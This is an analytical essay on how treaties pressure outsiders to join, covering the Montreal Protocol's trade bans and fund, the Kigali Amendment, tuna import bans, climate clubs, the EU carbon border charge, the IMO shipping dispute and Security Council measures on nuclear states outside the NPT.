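A state does better by joining when *k*/2 is greater than 10 + 50 − *k*/2, that is, when *k* is greater than 60. (This ignores the small effect of the state's own decision on *k*.) Below 60, members do worse than outsiders and leave, which makes membership even less attractive to the rest, until no members remain. Above 60, outsiders do worse and join, until every state is a member. Both outcomes are stable. With no members, a state that joined alone would lose about 60 and gain nothing. With 100 members, a state that left would lose 50 and save only 10.

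Suppose also that a protected ozone layer is worth more than 10 to each state. Every state then prefers full membership to none, but no state wants to go first. A rule on entry into force can solve this problem by binding nobody until 61 states have ratified, so that an early ratifier loses nothing if the others fail to follow. Once the sixty-first state ratifies, members lose 29.5 and outsiders 30.5, so the remaining states have a reason to join too. A rule that started the treaty at 30 members would fail, because each member would lose 45 and each outsider only 15.

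Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances before it could take effect. The consumption test mattered more than the number of states. American industry alone used about a third of all CFCs, so the treaty could not start without most of the major markets, and any state that stayed out faced a large bloc from the first day.

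The threshold also depends on the cost of joining, *c*, because joining is worthwhile only when *k* exceeds 50 + *c*. A fund that covered 8 of the 10 units would lower the threshold from 60 to 52, and a cheap substitute for CFCs would also lower it. Payments and trade bans therefore reinforce each other in this model, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards.

In the model, once every state has joined, none would leave even if the treaty did no good, because a state would lose more by leaving than the 10 it would save. The trade bans would hold members equally well whether or not the treaty was useful, so their success at attracting members is no evidence that the treaty does any good.

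Real states also differ from one another. A large country can make its own chemicals and sell them at home, so exclusion from foreign markets costs it less than it would cost a small exporter.

### Why the reluctant states joined

China, South Korea and India at first stayed out of the Protocol. China joined in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992. By then the import ban had begun and rich countries had agreed to pay, so either the ban or the money could have persuaded them.

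South Korea is the best case for trade pressure. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of what compliance would cost it were far above any aid it could expect. But in 1989 it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, mainly to the United States and Europe, and Article 4 threatened those exports with a possible ban on goods made with CFCs. The parties dropped that plan in 1993, the year after South Korea joined. If the threat did sway its government, it did so before anyone had found that customs officers could not enforce such a ban. South Korea was later entitled to aid as a developing country, but accepted a request from the parties not to draw on it.

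Taiwan also depended on exporting manufactured goods, but it could not join the Protocol because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It followed the Protocol's schedule anyway. Because it could not receive payments from the treaty's fund, its compliance is some of the clearest evidence that market access mattered. Even the exemption in paragraph 8 was awkward for Taiwan, because it refers to a "State" and requires a decision by a meeting in which China takes part.

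China and India had large home markets and less to fear from exclusion. Together they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, and their growing use of refrigerators could have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. Both governments said openly that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. Gallagher (1992) judged in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* that by 1990 the treaty had failed in its central objective of halting ozone depletion. In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. The parties set the fund at $160 million for 1991–93, with another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China, and added $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99.

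According to the OECD, few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting, and many joined soon afterwards. The trade bans and the ten-year delay had been in the treaty since 1987 but had not been enough to bring most of them in. The Fund also led some countries to rapidly build new capacity to make the chemicals, to qualify for more compensation.

The cost of compliance also fell much faster than predicted. American companies had argued that there were no workable alternatives to CFCs, on which more than $128 billion of installed equipment relied. But in October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could have substitutes on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. Some alternatives proved cheaper than CFCs. Hydrocarbon propellants in aerosols saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year, and Texas Instruments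 saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its processes so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, but firms that had switched to CFC-free designs increased theirs. Demand abroad was therefore shifting away from CFCs before the Protocol's ban on products began.

Membership at first required little of developing countries, which did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. The rules allowed China's consumption of CFCs and halons to almost double between 1986 and 1994, and India's to nearly triple. Developing countries that joined in 1991 or 1992 accepted distant cuts in return for immediate access to aid and trade.

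### What the statistics can add

Economists have written little about why states joined the original treaty. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, cite one paper on accession, by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg in 2003. Their own study tested whether countries in more regional trade agreements ratified the four amendments of the 1990s sooner, and whether ozone clauses in those agreements made a further difference. Forty-four agreements contain such clauses, which require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or to comply with the Protocol.

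For the 1990 amendment, membership in a trade agreement was associated with a 36 to 45 per cent higher chance of ratifying in any given year, and an ozone clause in the agreement with a further 22 to 30 per cent. The estimates for the other amendments are also positive but vary widely, with the effect of a clause ranging from 10 to 180 per cent. Governments that become more open to the world may sign trade agreements and environmental treaties at the same time, without one causing the other. Lundberg and colleagues left out the 1987 Protocol itself because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement included an ozone clause, so their results cannot show why South Korea or China joined.

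They also report that developing countries took 6.9 years on average to ratify the original Protocol and 7.8 years to ratify the 1990 amendment. The ban on trading that amendment's chemicals with states outside it began in August 1993. Many countries were subject to the ban for years before they ratified, so exclusion cannot have been very painful for those countries, at least.

The OECD concluded that nobody can measure the separate effects of the bans and the payments. It suggested that the Fund first brought in China and India, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then made joining the sensible choice for almost everyone else. Evidence from individual countries supports this account, although it rests on a handful of cases and on what governments said at the time. Trade pressure probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan. It does not account for the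 accession of China and India, which had demanded funding in return for joining.

### The bans and world trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on goods of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires each member to give every other member's products the best treatment it gives any country's (Article I) and prohibits bans on imports or exports (Article XI). A WTO member that has joined the Protocol appears to breach both rules if it bans CFCs from a WTO member that has not joined, while admitting them from parties.

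Its defence would lie in two of the exceptions in Article XX. One covers measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The other covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. In either case the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

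The Protocol's bans fit these conditions fairly well. Ozone depletion harms health, the parties restrict their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientific panels advise them on what is needed. Paragraph 8 helps most with the rule on discrimination, because it lets a non-party that makes the same cuts keep trading. The "necessary" test is harder to meet, because WTO panels had read it to mean that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and a complainant could argue that payments from the Fund would have been enough. A developing country still in its ten-year delay would have the weakest defence, since it could increase its own use of CFCs while barring CFCs from a non-party that was doing the same.

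When the OECD reported in 1997, no government had brought a legal case against the trade bans. Only 24 states were still outside the Protocol, none of them a significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting substances, and few governments would have wanted to challenge a treaty that nearly all the others had joined. The question of whether the bans were legal lost most of its practical importance as the remaining states joined, and membership became universal in 2009.

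### The Kigali Amendment and the ban due in 2033

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and their first substitutes with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule, which requires rich countries to cut their production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut theirs by 80 per cent by 2045. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

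The Kigali Amendment has two thresholds for entry into force, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Twenty ratifications were enough to start the cuts in HFCs in 2019. The bans on trading HFCs with non-parties needed seventy, and begin on 1 January 2033. The negotiators gave hold-outs fourteen years' notice, compared with one year for imports under the original treaty, and ensured that a sizeable group of states would have joined before anyone had to stop trading. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) presented the coming ban and the offer of money to governments as reasons to ratify early. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* observes that the amendment has made the rules on non-parties significant again.

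According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified by 18 November 2026. The other 22 include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Most ratifications therefore came many years before any trade ban could take effect, so only the prospect of a ban could have influenced them. Aid was available sooner, and by October 2026 the Fund had approved $174.5 million for the first plans of 91 countries.

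The Fund's money may be tighter from now on. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the parties' experts had estimated the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need, although the Secretariat described the support as adequate.

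The 2033 ban is narrower than the one on CFCs because it covers only HFCs themselves, not products that contain them. A non-party's factories could therefore still export air conditioners to members, but they would need HFCs to fill them, and China, India, the United States and the European Union have all ratified the amendment. A state still outside in 2033 will have to make its own HFCs, do without, or satisfy the parties under paragraph 8 that it is already complying.

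## Trade pressure on outsiders after Montreal, and pressure in return

Several other treaties restrict trade with states that have not joined, and most, like the Montreal Protocol, exempt non-parties that meet the members' standards. Fishing nations have banned imports from particular countries, and economists have proposed tariffs to draw states into a climate agreement. But trade pressure can also work against a regime. In 2025 the United States threatened governments that supported a charge on shipping emissions, and governments have still not adopted it.

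### Wildlife, waste, chemicals and mercury

Four treaties show how much the terms for outsiders vary.

| Treaty | Trade with non-parties | What a non-party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Endangered species (CITES), 1973 | Allowed on conditions | Issue papers comparable to the treaty's permits |
| Hazardous waste (Basel Convention), 1989 | Banned in both directions | Make a separate agreement with standards no weaker than the treaty's |
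| Chemical weapons, 1993: Schedules 1 and 2 | Banned | No exception |
| Chemical weapons, 1993: Schedule 3 | Exports to non-parties allowed on conditions | Certify the use and the final user in writing |
| Mercury (Minamata Convention), 2013 | Allowed on conditions | Consent in writing and certify safe handling and a permitted use |

Wildlife traders exploited the CITES exception for trade with non-parties by sending animals and plants through those countries, whose papers made a forbidden trade look legal, as de Anzizu (2023) explains in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. In 1994 the parties decided to accept such papers only if the non-party had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible. The Basel Convention has no similar check on the separate agreements that let its parties trade waste with non-parties,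 which de Anzizu considers a weakness. The United States signed that convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and it still trades hazardous waste with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement. Basel's ban on trade with non-parties has therefore put little pressure on the United States, the largest economy outside the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest rules for the chemicals that industry needs least. Schedule 1 covers substances such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Since 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, parties have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which factories use in large quantities to make plastics, and a non-party can still buy it with a certificate. These rules make weapons harder to build,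 but they give states little reason to join. Syria stayed out for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began, and joined in 2013 only under threat of force.

The mercury treaty relies on certificates that non-parties issue themselves. A non-party government that wants to buy mercury certifies that it protects health and the environment, and one that wants to sell certifies that the metal did not come from sources the treaty rules out, such as newly opened mines. A party may even waive the certificate for imports if it comprehensively restricts its own mercury exports.

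### The tuna bans

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members, which numbered 24 in 1997. The members had cut their catches of Atlantic bluefin, an overfished species, but boats registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama, which did not belong to the commission, kept fishing. Every shipment of bluefin into a member country had to carry a document showing where it came from, so the members could see how much these countries were selling. In 1995 the members formally named all three as undermining the limits.

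The commission gave them a year to respond. Belize did not answer, and Honduras answered but did nothing, according to ICCAT (1996). Observers had also sighted vessels from both countries in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin spawn. The members agreed to ban bluefin imports from the two countries from August 1997. Panama had passed a resolution to control its boats, so the commission postponed the ban on its fish until January 1998 and offered to drop it if Panama could prove that its boats had changed their practices (ICCAT 1996).

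Japan's participation made the bans effective. It imported about 90 per cent of the world's bluefin harvest, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (1997), the American fisheries agency. The United States was importing no Atlantic bluefin from the three countries, and banned imports mainly to close a possible alternative market and support the other members.

All three countries eventually changed their policies. Panama stopped registering bluefin vessels in November 1997 and joined the commission in December 1998. It also cut its register to 85 licensed fishing vessels. ICCAT (1999) lifted the ban despite concern that some Panamanian boats might still be breaking the rules.

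Honduras took longer, and the members added a ban on its swordfish in June 2000. Honduras cancelled the registration of the vessels the commission had complained about. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, attributes this partly to the import bans. Honduras joined the commission in January 2001, and that year the commission agreed to lift the bluefin and swordfish bans.

Belize was the slowest to join. By 2002 it had struck many vessels off its register and rewritten its fishing law, and ICCAT (2002) agreed to end the bans on Belizean tuna and swordfish from January 2004. Belize became a member only in July 2005, according to Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. The bans therefore depended on how a country's boats fished, and a country could have them lifted without joining. ICCAT also imposed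 trade bans on its own members, starting with Equatorial Guinea in 1999, according to the magazine Salt Water Sportsman.

The bans changed governments' behaviour more than the fleet's. ICCAT later found evidence that many owners had reflagged their vessels to evade its rules and trade measures. It then sanctioned St Vincent and the Grenadines, Sierra Leone and landlocked Bolivia, keeping the measures against Bolivia until 2011, according to ICCAT's *History of Actions Taken by the Commission* (2018). A government that earns fees from registering foreign-owned boats probably loses little by striking them off, and the owner can register again elsewhere. Not every reform lasted. The European Union later gave Belize a "red card", its label for countries that do not co-operate against illegal fishing, according to *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing* (2016).

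### Nordhaus's climate club

The American economist William Nordhaus proposed a tariff to make staying out of a climate agreement costly. *Climate Clubs* (2015) begins with countries acting alone. Let *γ* be the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. Let *θ* be a country's share of world output, which Nordhaus assumes is also its share of the damage. A country that considers only its own interest will cut a tonne of emissions if doing so costs less than *θγ*. If *γ* is $25 a tonne and the country has a tenth of world output, it will spend up to $2.50 a tonne, although the world would gain from spending up to $25.

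The world average price, weighted by output, is *γ* times the sum of *θ*². For ten equal countries that sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so the average price is a tenth of what it should be. With the actual sizes of national economies, it is about 12 per cent of what it should be.

An agreement without penalties improves very little on this. When Nordhaus modelled identical countries, only groups of two or three held together. Each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the group, which increases what any member could save by leaving.

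In the proposed club, members agree to keep their domestic carbon price at or above a target, through a tax or tradable permits. They charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four target prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. He counted a club as stable if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

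In his example of the United States, the target is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it gains $35.5 billion a year inside and loses $8.6 billion outside. Much of the gain comes from the tariffs it charges countries that are still outside, and that part would disappear if every country joined. Even then, the United States would have a reason to stay, because with a 2 per cent tariff, leaving would cost it about $10 billion in trade and save it only $8.2 billion.

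| Target price per tonne of CO2 | Cut in world emissions if all join | Tariff that holds a large club together |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | about 5% |
| $100 | 72% | none up to 10% holds every region |

No region joined at any target carbon price when the tariff was zero. The club breaks down at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the target price, while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before. In the model, quadrupling the price makes cuts four times as deep and sixteen times as costly. The United States would therefore save about $130 billion by staying out at $100, compared with $8.2 billion at $25. Most regions prefer to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff covers little of an outsider's trade, which gives the remaining members another reason to leave, whereas the tipping point of the Montreal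 Protocol worked in favor of joining. At middling tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price across the world than a target of $50.

Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation. He wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the climate club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, and he warned that linking climate policy to trade could damage the trading system. He also assumed that governments maximise national income, which is a lot to assume of states that oppose carbon pricing on principle.

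In later models, clubs reach higher carbon prices with harsher penalties or fewer full members. Bourany (2024) found that the best club would include every country except Russia and have a $100 carbon tax, but would need a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposed an inner group that sets a high price and an outer group that must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. The only stable inner group in the model was the United States and the European Union, which makes the design hard to use while the American government opposes carbon charges.

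### The EU's charge on carbon in goods

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. It has been binding since January 2026 and covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at a price that follows the EU's own carbon market, but they can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the price per tonne of carbon dioxide is €80 in the EU and €30 at home, the full charge would be 2 × (€80 − €30), or €100. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 while it withdraws the free permits it gives its own producers.

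This calculation does not depend on whether a country belongs to a climate treaty. The same rule applies to steel from India, a party to the Paris Agreement, and steel from the United States, which has left it. This makes the charge easier to defend under trade law than a penalty for staying out of a treaty, although Russia challenged the charge at the WTO in 2025.

The charge is also a weaker way to change what a country does at home. Nordhaus rejected duties of this kind for his purpose. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A steelmaker with several plants can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge still gives foreign governments one good reason to tax carbon themselves, because they then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

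### The threat against the shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, tried to put a price on emissions across the whole industry, which produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the emissions from ships' fuel and tighten the limit over time. A ship over the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

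The framework was to be an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The United States is a party to MARPOL and could have objected to the amendment, which would have made it a non-party for that amendment alone. But parties may not treat non-parties' ships better than other ships in their ports, so American ships would still have faced the charge abroad. The United States therefore had a reason to stop other governments from adopting the amendment.

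The United States withdrew from the talks on a net-zero framework for international shipping in April 2025 and warned of "reciprocal measures". Four cabinet secretaries repeated the government's opposition that August in a joint statement published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2025). Just before the October meeting that was to adopt the framework, the government said it was considering sanctions, port fees, and restrictions on visas and port access against states that supported it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

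Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which members approved by 57 votes to 49, according to the ship-inspection company Bureau Veritas. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April. The American threats probably changed some of those votes, but oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a charge on emissions, and no public evidence shows how many governments gave in to the pressure.

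American pressure continued in 2026. In a cable described in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, the State Department opposed any fee on ships' emissions and ruled out a fund financed by such a fee. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that the framework came through a round of talks in September largely intact. Later that autumn several delegations argued that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

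The members met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and again held no vote. They agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The outline replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single one that would split later, at a date not yet set, and leaves the size of the cuts open. It also lets companies that miss the targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. Tonga objected that the text only put off the main disputes.

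The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The talks in April 2027 will work from the new text and will not reopen the framework approved in 2025, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a result through without unity would make the rules harder to carry out. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

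### When exclusion works

The effect of trade pressure depends most on the size of the members' market. Because Japan belonged to the commission, a ban cut a bluefin exporter off from about nine-tenths of its possible customers. The European Union buys only part of the world's steel, so a producer that dislikes the charge can sell to other countries.

To work, exclusion must also deprive the outsider of something it cannot easily replace. The Montreal Protocol's bans therefore put more pressure on South Korea, which relied on customers abroad, than on China. Plans to deny advanced AI chips to states outside an agreement depend on the same condition. But goods that are hard to replace are often expensive for members to give up too, which is one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention still lets members sell phosgene to outsiders.

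Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places beyond the members' reach, depends on how easily the business can move. A fishing boat can change its flag with some paperwork, but a chemical plant takes years to build. ICCAT eventually began listing individual vessels so that a boat could not escape its record by changing its flag.

Finally, the members must be willing to bear the outsider's response. Every state listed as sanctioned in ICCAT's 2018 history has a small economy. This is partly because small states were the ones registering foreign boats, but larger members also broke the rules. Brazil and China exceeded their 1998 quotas and faced other penalties in the same year that Equatorial Guinea faced a trade ban. In the shipping dispute, most governments supported the framework, including the European Union and China, and together they had far more trade than the United States.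 But the United States threatened governments individually, and the framework did not commit its supporters to share the losses if those threats were carried out.

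## The Security Council and the nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A government under trade pressure can still stay outside a treaty if it accepts the losses. The UN Security Council can remove that choice, because its decisions bind every UN member under Article 25 of the Charter. The Council has used this power unevenly on the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, imposing heavy sanctions on North Korea, which says it left the treaty, and none on India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined.

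### What the Council can order

Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39, Article 41 allows it to order measures short of force, such as a trade embargo. If those would be inadequate, Article 42 allows military action, which in practice the Council authorises willing members to carry out. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst 2004) explains that under Article 103 these decisions override a state's other international obligations. A government that cuts off trade on the Council's orders therefore does not breach its trade agreements.

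Article 39 requires no breach of law, so the Council can act against a hold-out where countermeasures would be illegal. However, while a paragraph of a resolution in which the Council "decides" something normally binds, one in which it "calls upon" or "urges" states to act normally does not.

The main limit on the Council is the veto. The five permanent members are also the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so the Council cannot act against any of them, or against a state that one of them chooses to protect. It is unclear whether any court can review the Council's decisions.

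### The So San

A 2002 case showed how little other states could do without a Council order. On 9 December, at the request of the United States, Spanish forces boarded a North Korean freighter, the So San, in the Arabian Sea and found 15 Scud missiles under 40,000 sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and two days later the United States let the ship deliver them.

According to Kerr, in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, the ship flew no flag and its crew had obscured its name. The boarding was lawful because a warship may stop a vessel on the high seas that appears to have no nationality. But the White House admitted, in a statement quoted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that the right to search did not include a right to keep the cargo. No treaty banned missile sales, as the Carnegie Endowment (2002) pointed out, and the United States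 sold missiles too. Friedman (2003), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, judged that releasing the shipment was legally correct.

On 31 May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments co-operate to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned that it could make the world less stable if the United States managed to include a right of pre-emptive self-defence. The participants instead agreed to act within existing law. They search ships that are in their own ports and waters or fly their flags, and ask other governments for permission to board the rest. The United States also signed boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries that register large numbers of foreign-owned ships.

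The initiative made it easier to get consent quickly but gave nobody a new right to seize cargo. If the So San had sailed again in 2004, the United States would have had no better ground for taking the missiles. That changed in October 2006, when the Council's Resolution 1718 forbade North Korea to export missiles and all UN members to buy them. In 2009 the Council also ordered members to seize any such cargo they found during inspections.

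### Resolution 1540

The Council had already gone further in one respect, by making a rule for all states at once. Its *Resolution 1540* (2004) ordered every state not to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, possess, transfer or use such weapons, and that punish attempts, accomplices and financing. They must account for weapons and related materials, protect them physically, and control borders and exports.

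The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition covers terrorist groups and also companies that ship chemical weapons without a permit. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observed that the third duty is broader, since a state must secure these materials whoever holds them. India, Israel and Pakistan may therefore keep their nuclear weapons, but they must guard them and prevent anyone from selling the technology.

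In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad, and the president pardoned him. Two months later Pakistan's ambassador, probably with Khan in mind, welcomed the word "henceforth" in the Security Council's new resolution because it meant that the rules were not retroactive.

Pakistan was then a member of the Council and voted for the resolution, which passed by fifteen votes to none. Its ambassador nevertheless said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). He argued that fifteen states do not represent the rest, and that the Council could never enforce the disarmament promises of its five permanent members. He also said that Pakistan would refuse any inspection of its nuclear facilities. India was not on the Council, but its ambassador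 protested similarly the day before the vote. In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004) wrote that the Charter did not empower the Council to make laws or treaties for everyone, and that India would accept no obligation from a treaty it had not signed.

The Council had almost always dealt with particular conflicts. Its only earlier resolution of this general kind was Resolution 1373, passed against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some governments also feared that the United States might treat a resolution under Chapter VII, the Charter's enforcement chapter, as permission to use force against countries that were slow to comply.

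The sponsors answered that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and left a gap in dealing with terrorists and smugglers, and that a new treaty could take years. Britain and the United States gave assurances that the resolution did not authorise enforcement, and Britain said that enforcement would need a new Council decision. More than thirty states outside the Council spoke in an open debate, and the sponsors revised the text three times. They left each state to write its own laws and provided that nothing in the resolution would alter the rights and duties of NPT parties.

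The sponsors had the better case on the narrow legal point. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", without limiting the Council to particular disputes, and India accepted the Charter when it joined the UN. The objection about who makes the rules is harder to answer, because only the permanent members can veto a general rule that would hurt them. This mattered less in 2004 than it might have, because hardly any government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the Council could impose a rule that an important state actually opposed.

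India complied despite its protest. Its parliament passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in May 2005 to implement Resolution 1540, according to *UNSCR 1540*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA. India was also seeking access to foreign nuclear technology at the time, so it had another reason to show that its controls were strict.

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their laws, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. But filing a report is much easier than policing a border. The Council set up its monitoring committee for at most two years but has kept renewing it, and a full review is due by December 2027. In March, the committee's expert group had only six of its nine members. The United States wanted to give the experts more freedom,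 while Russia wanted the committee to direct them strictly.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

The Council has been much more cautious about the hold-outs' own weapons. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that there be no more. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and urged them to join the NPT, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Both governments declared their own moratoriums on testing but kept their weapons and stayed out of the treaty.

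The United States used its own law to punish India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests. An act of 1994 required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit to a country that tested, and to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. This hurt Pakistan more than India, because its economy was smaller and it depended on foreign lenders. The sanctions also had a cost for Americans, because Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat, and by mid-July Congress had exempted food exports. President Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries in September 2001, when he wanted their help after the attacks on the United States.

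India later received a concession on nuclear trade that Pakistan did not. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's first test in 1974, had refused since 1992 to sell reactors and fuel to most states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In September 2008 its 45 members, which decide by consensus, exempted India from that condition. The United States had pressed hard for the exemption, partly because it saw India as a counterweight to China. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, keep its test moratorium and follow the group's export rules.

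A non-party earns the Montreal Protocol's exemption by meeting the protocol's conditions, but India did not meet the central condition of the NPT, which is to have no nuclear weapons. Supporters pointed out that India would never have met that condition and that inspectors could now enter reactors that had been closed to them. Critics replied that India could burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and the United States refused.

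These cases suggest that a state with a large market and powerful friends can stay outside the treaty with little penalty, at least after a few years. They also weaken the incentive for others to join, since a state that gave up nuclear weapons could see a hold-out receive much of the trade the treaty offered as a reward. The NPT has still kept almost all its members, so the damage seems limited.

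Israel has faced even lighter penalties. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although almost every outside expert believes it does, and it has never openly tested one, so the American sanctions on testing did not apply. The United States has also protected it in the Council. In 1981, after Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor, the Council called on Israel to accept safeguards on its nuclear facilities but did not follow up. Israel's main penalty has been that it has no exemption like India's, so the suppliers' rules still prevent it from buying power reactors.

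### North Korea

North Korea faced few immediate consequences for leaving the NPT in 2003. The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions, partly because China preferred negotiation. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council responded with Resolution 1718 five days later.

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII, and its main orders were binding. It required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons completely and to suspend its missile programme. It also banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods, and told members to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in the programmes.

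The Council also avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and ordered it to meet the obligations that apply to parties. North Korea therefore owed those duties under the UN Charter whether or not it had lawfully left the treaty. The Council could in principle have given the same order to India or Pakistan in 1998.

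Two differences may explain why the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea but not on India or Pakistan. North Korea had made promises under the NPT and broken them before it left, while India and Pakistan had never made any. North Korea was also poor and isolated, and in 2006 even China was angry enough to vote for sanctions. The second difference probably mattered more, since the Council does not need a treaty breach to act.

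Sanctions made North Korea poorer without disarming it. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of oil, but the country had tested five more nuclear devices. Its ships evaded the oil cap by taking on fuel from other vessels at sea, as the Council's experts repeatedly reported. In March 2024 Russia, which had been receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of that expert panel. The sanctions remained binding, but the Council lost its main way of tracking violations.

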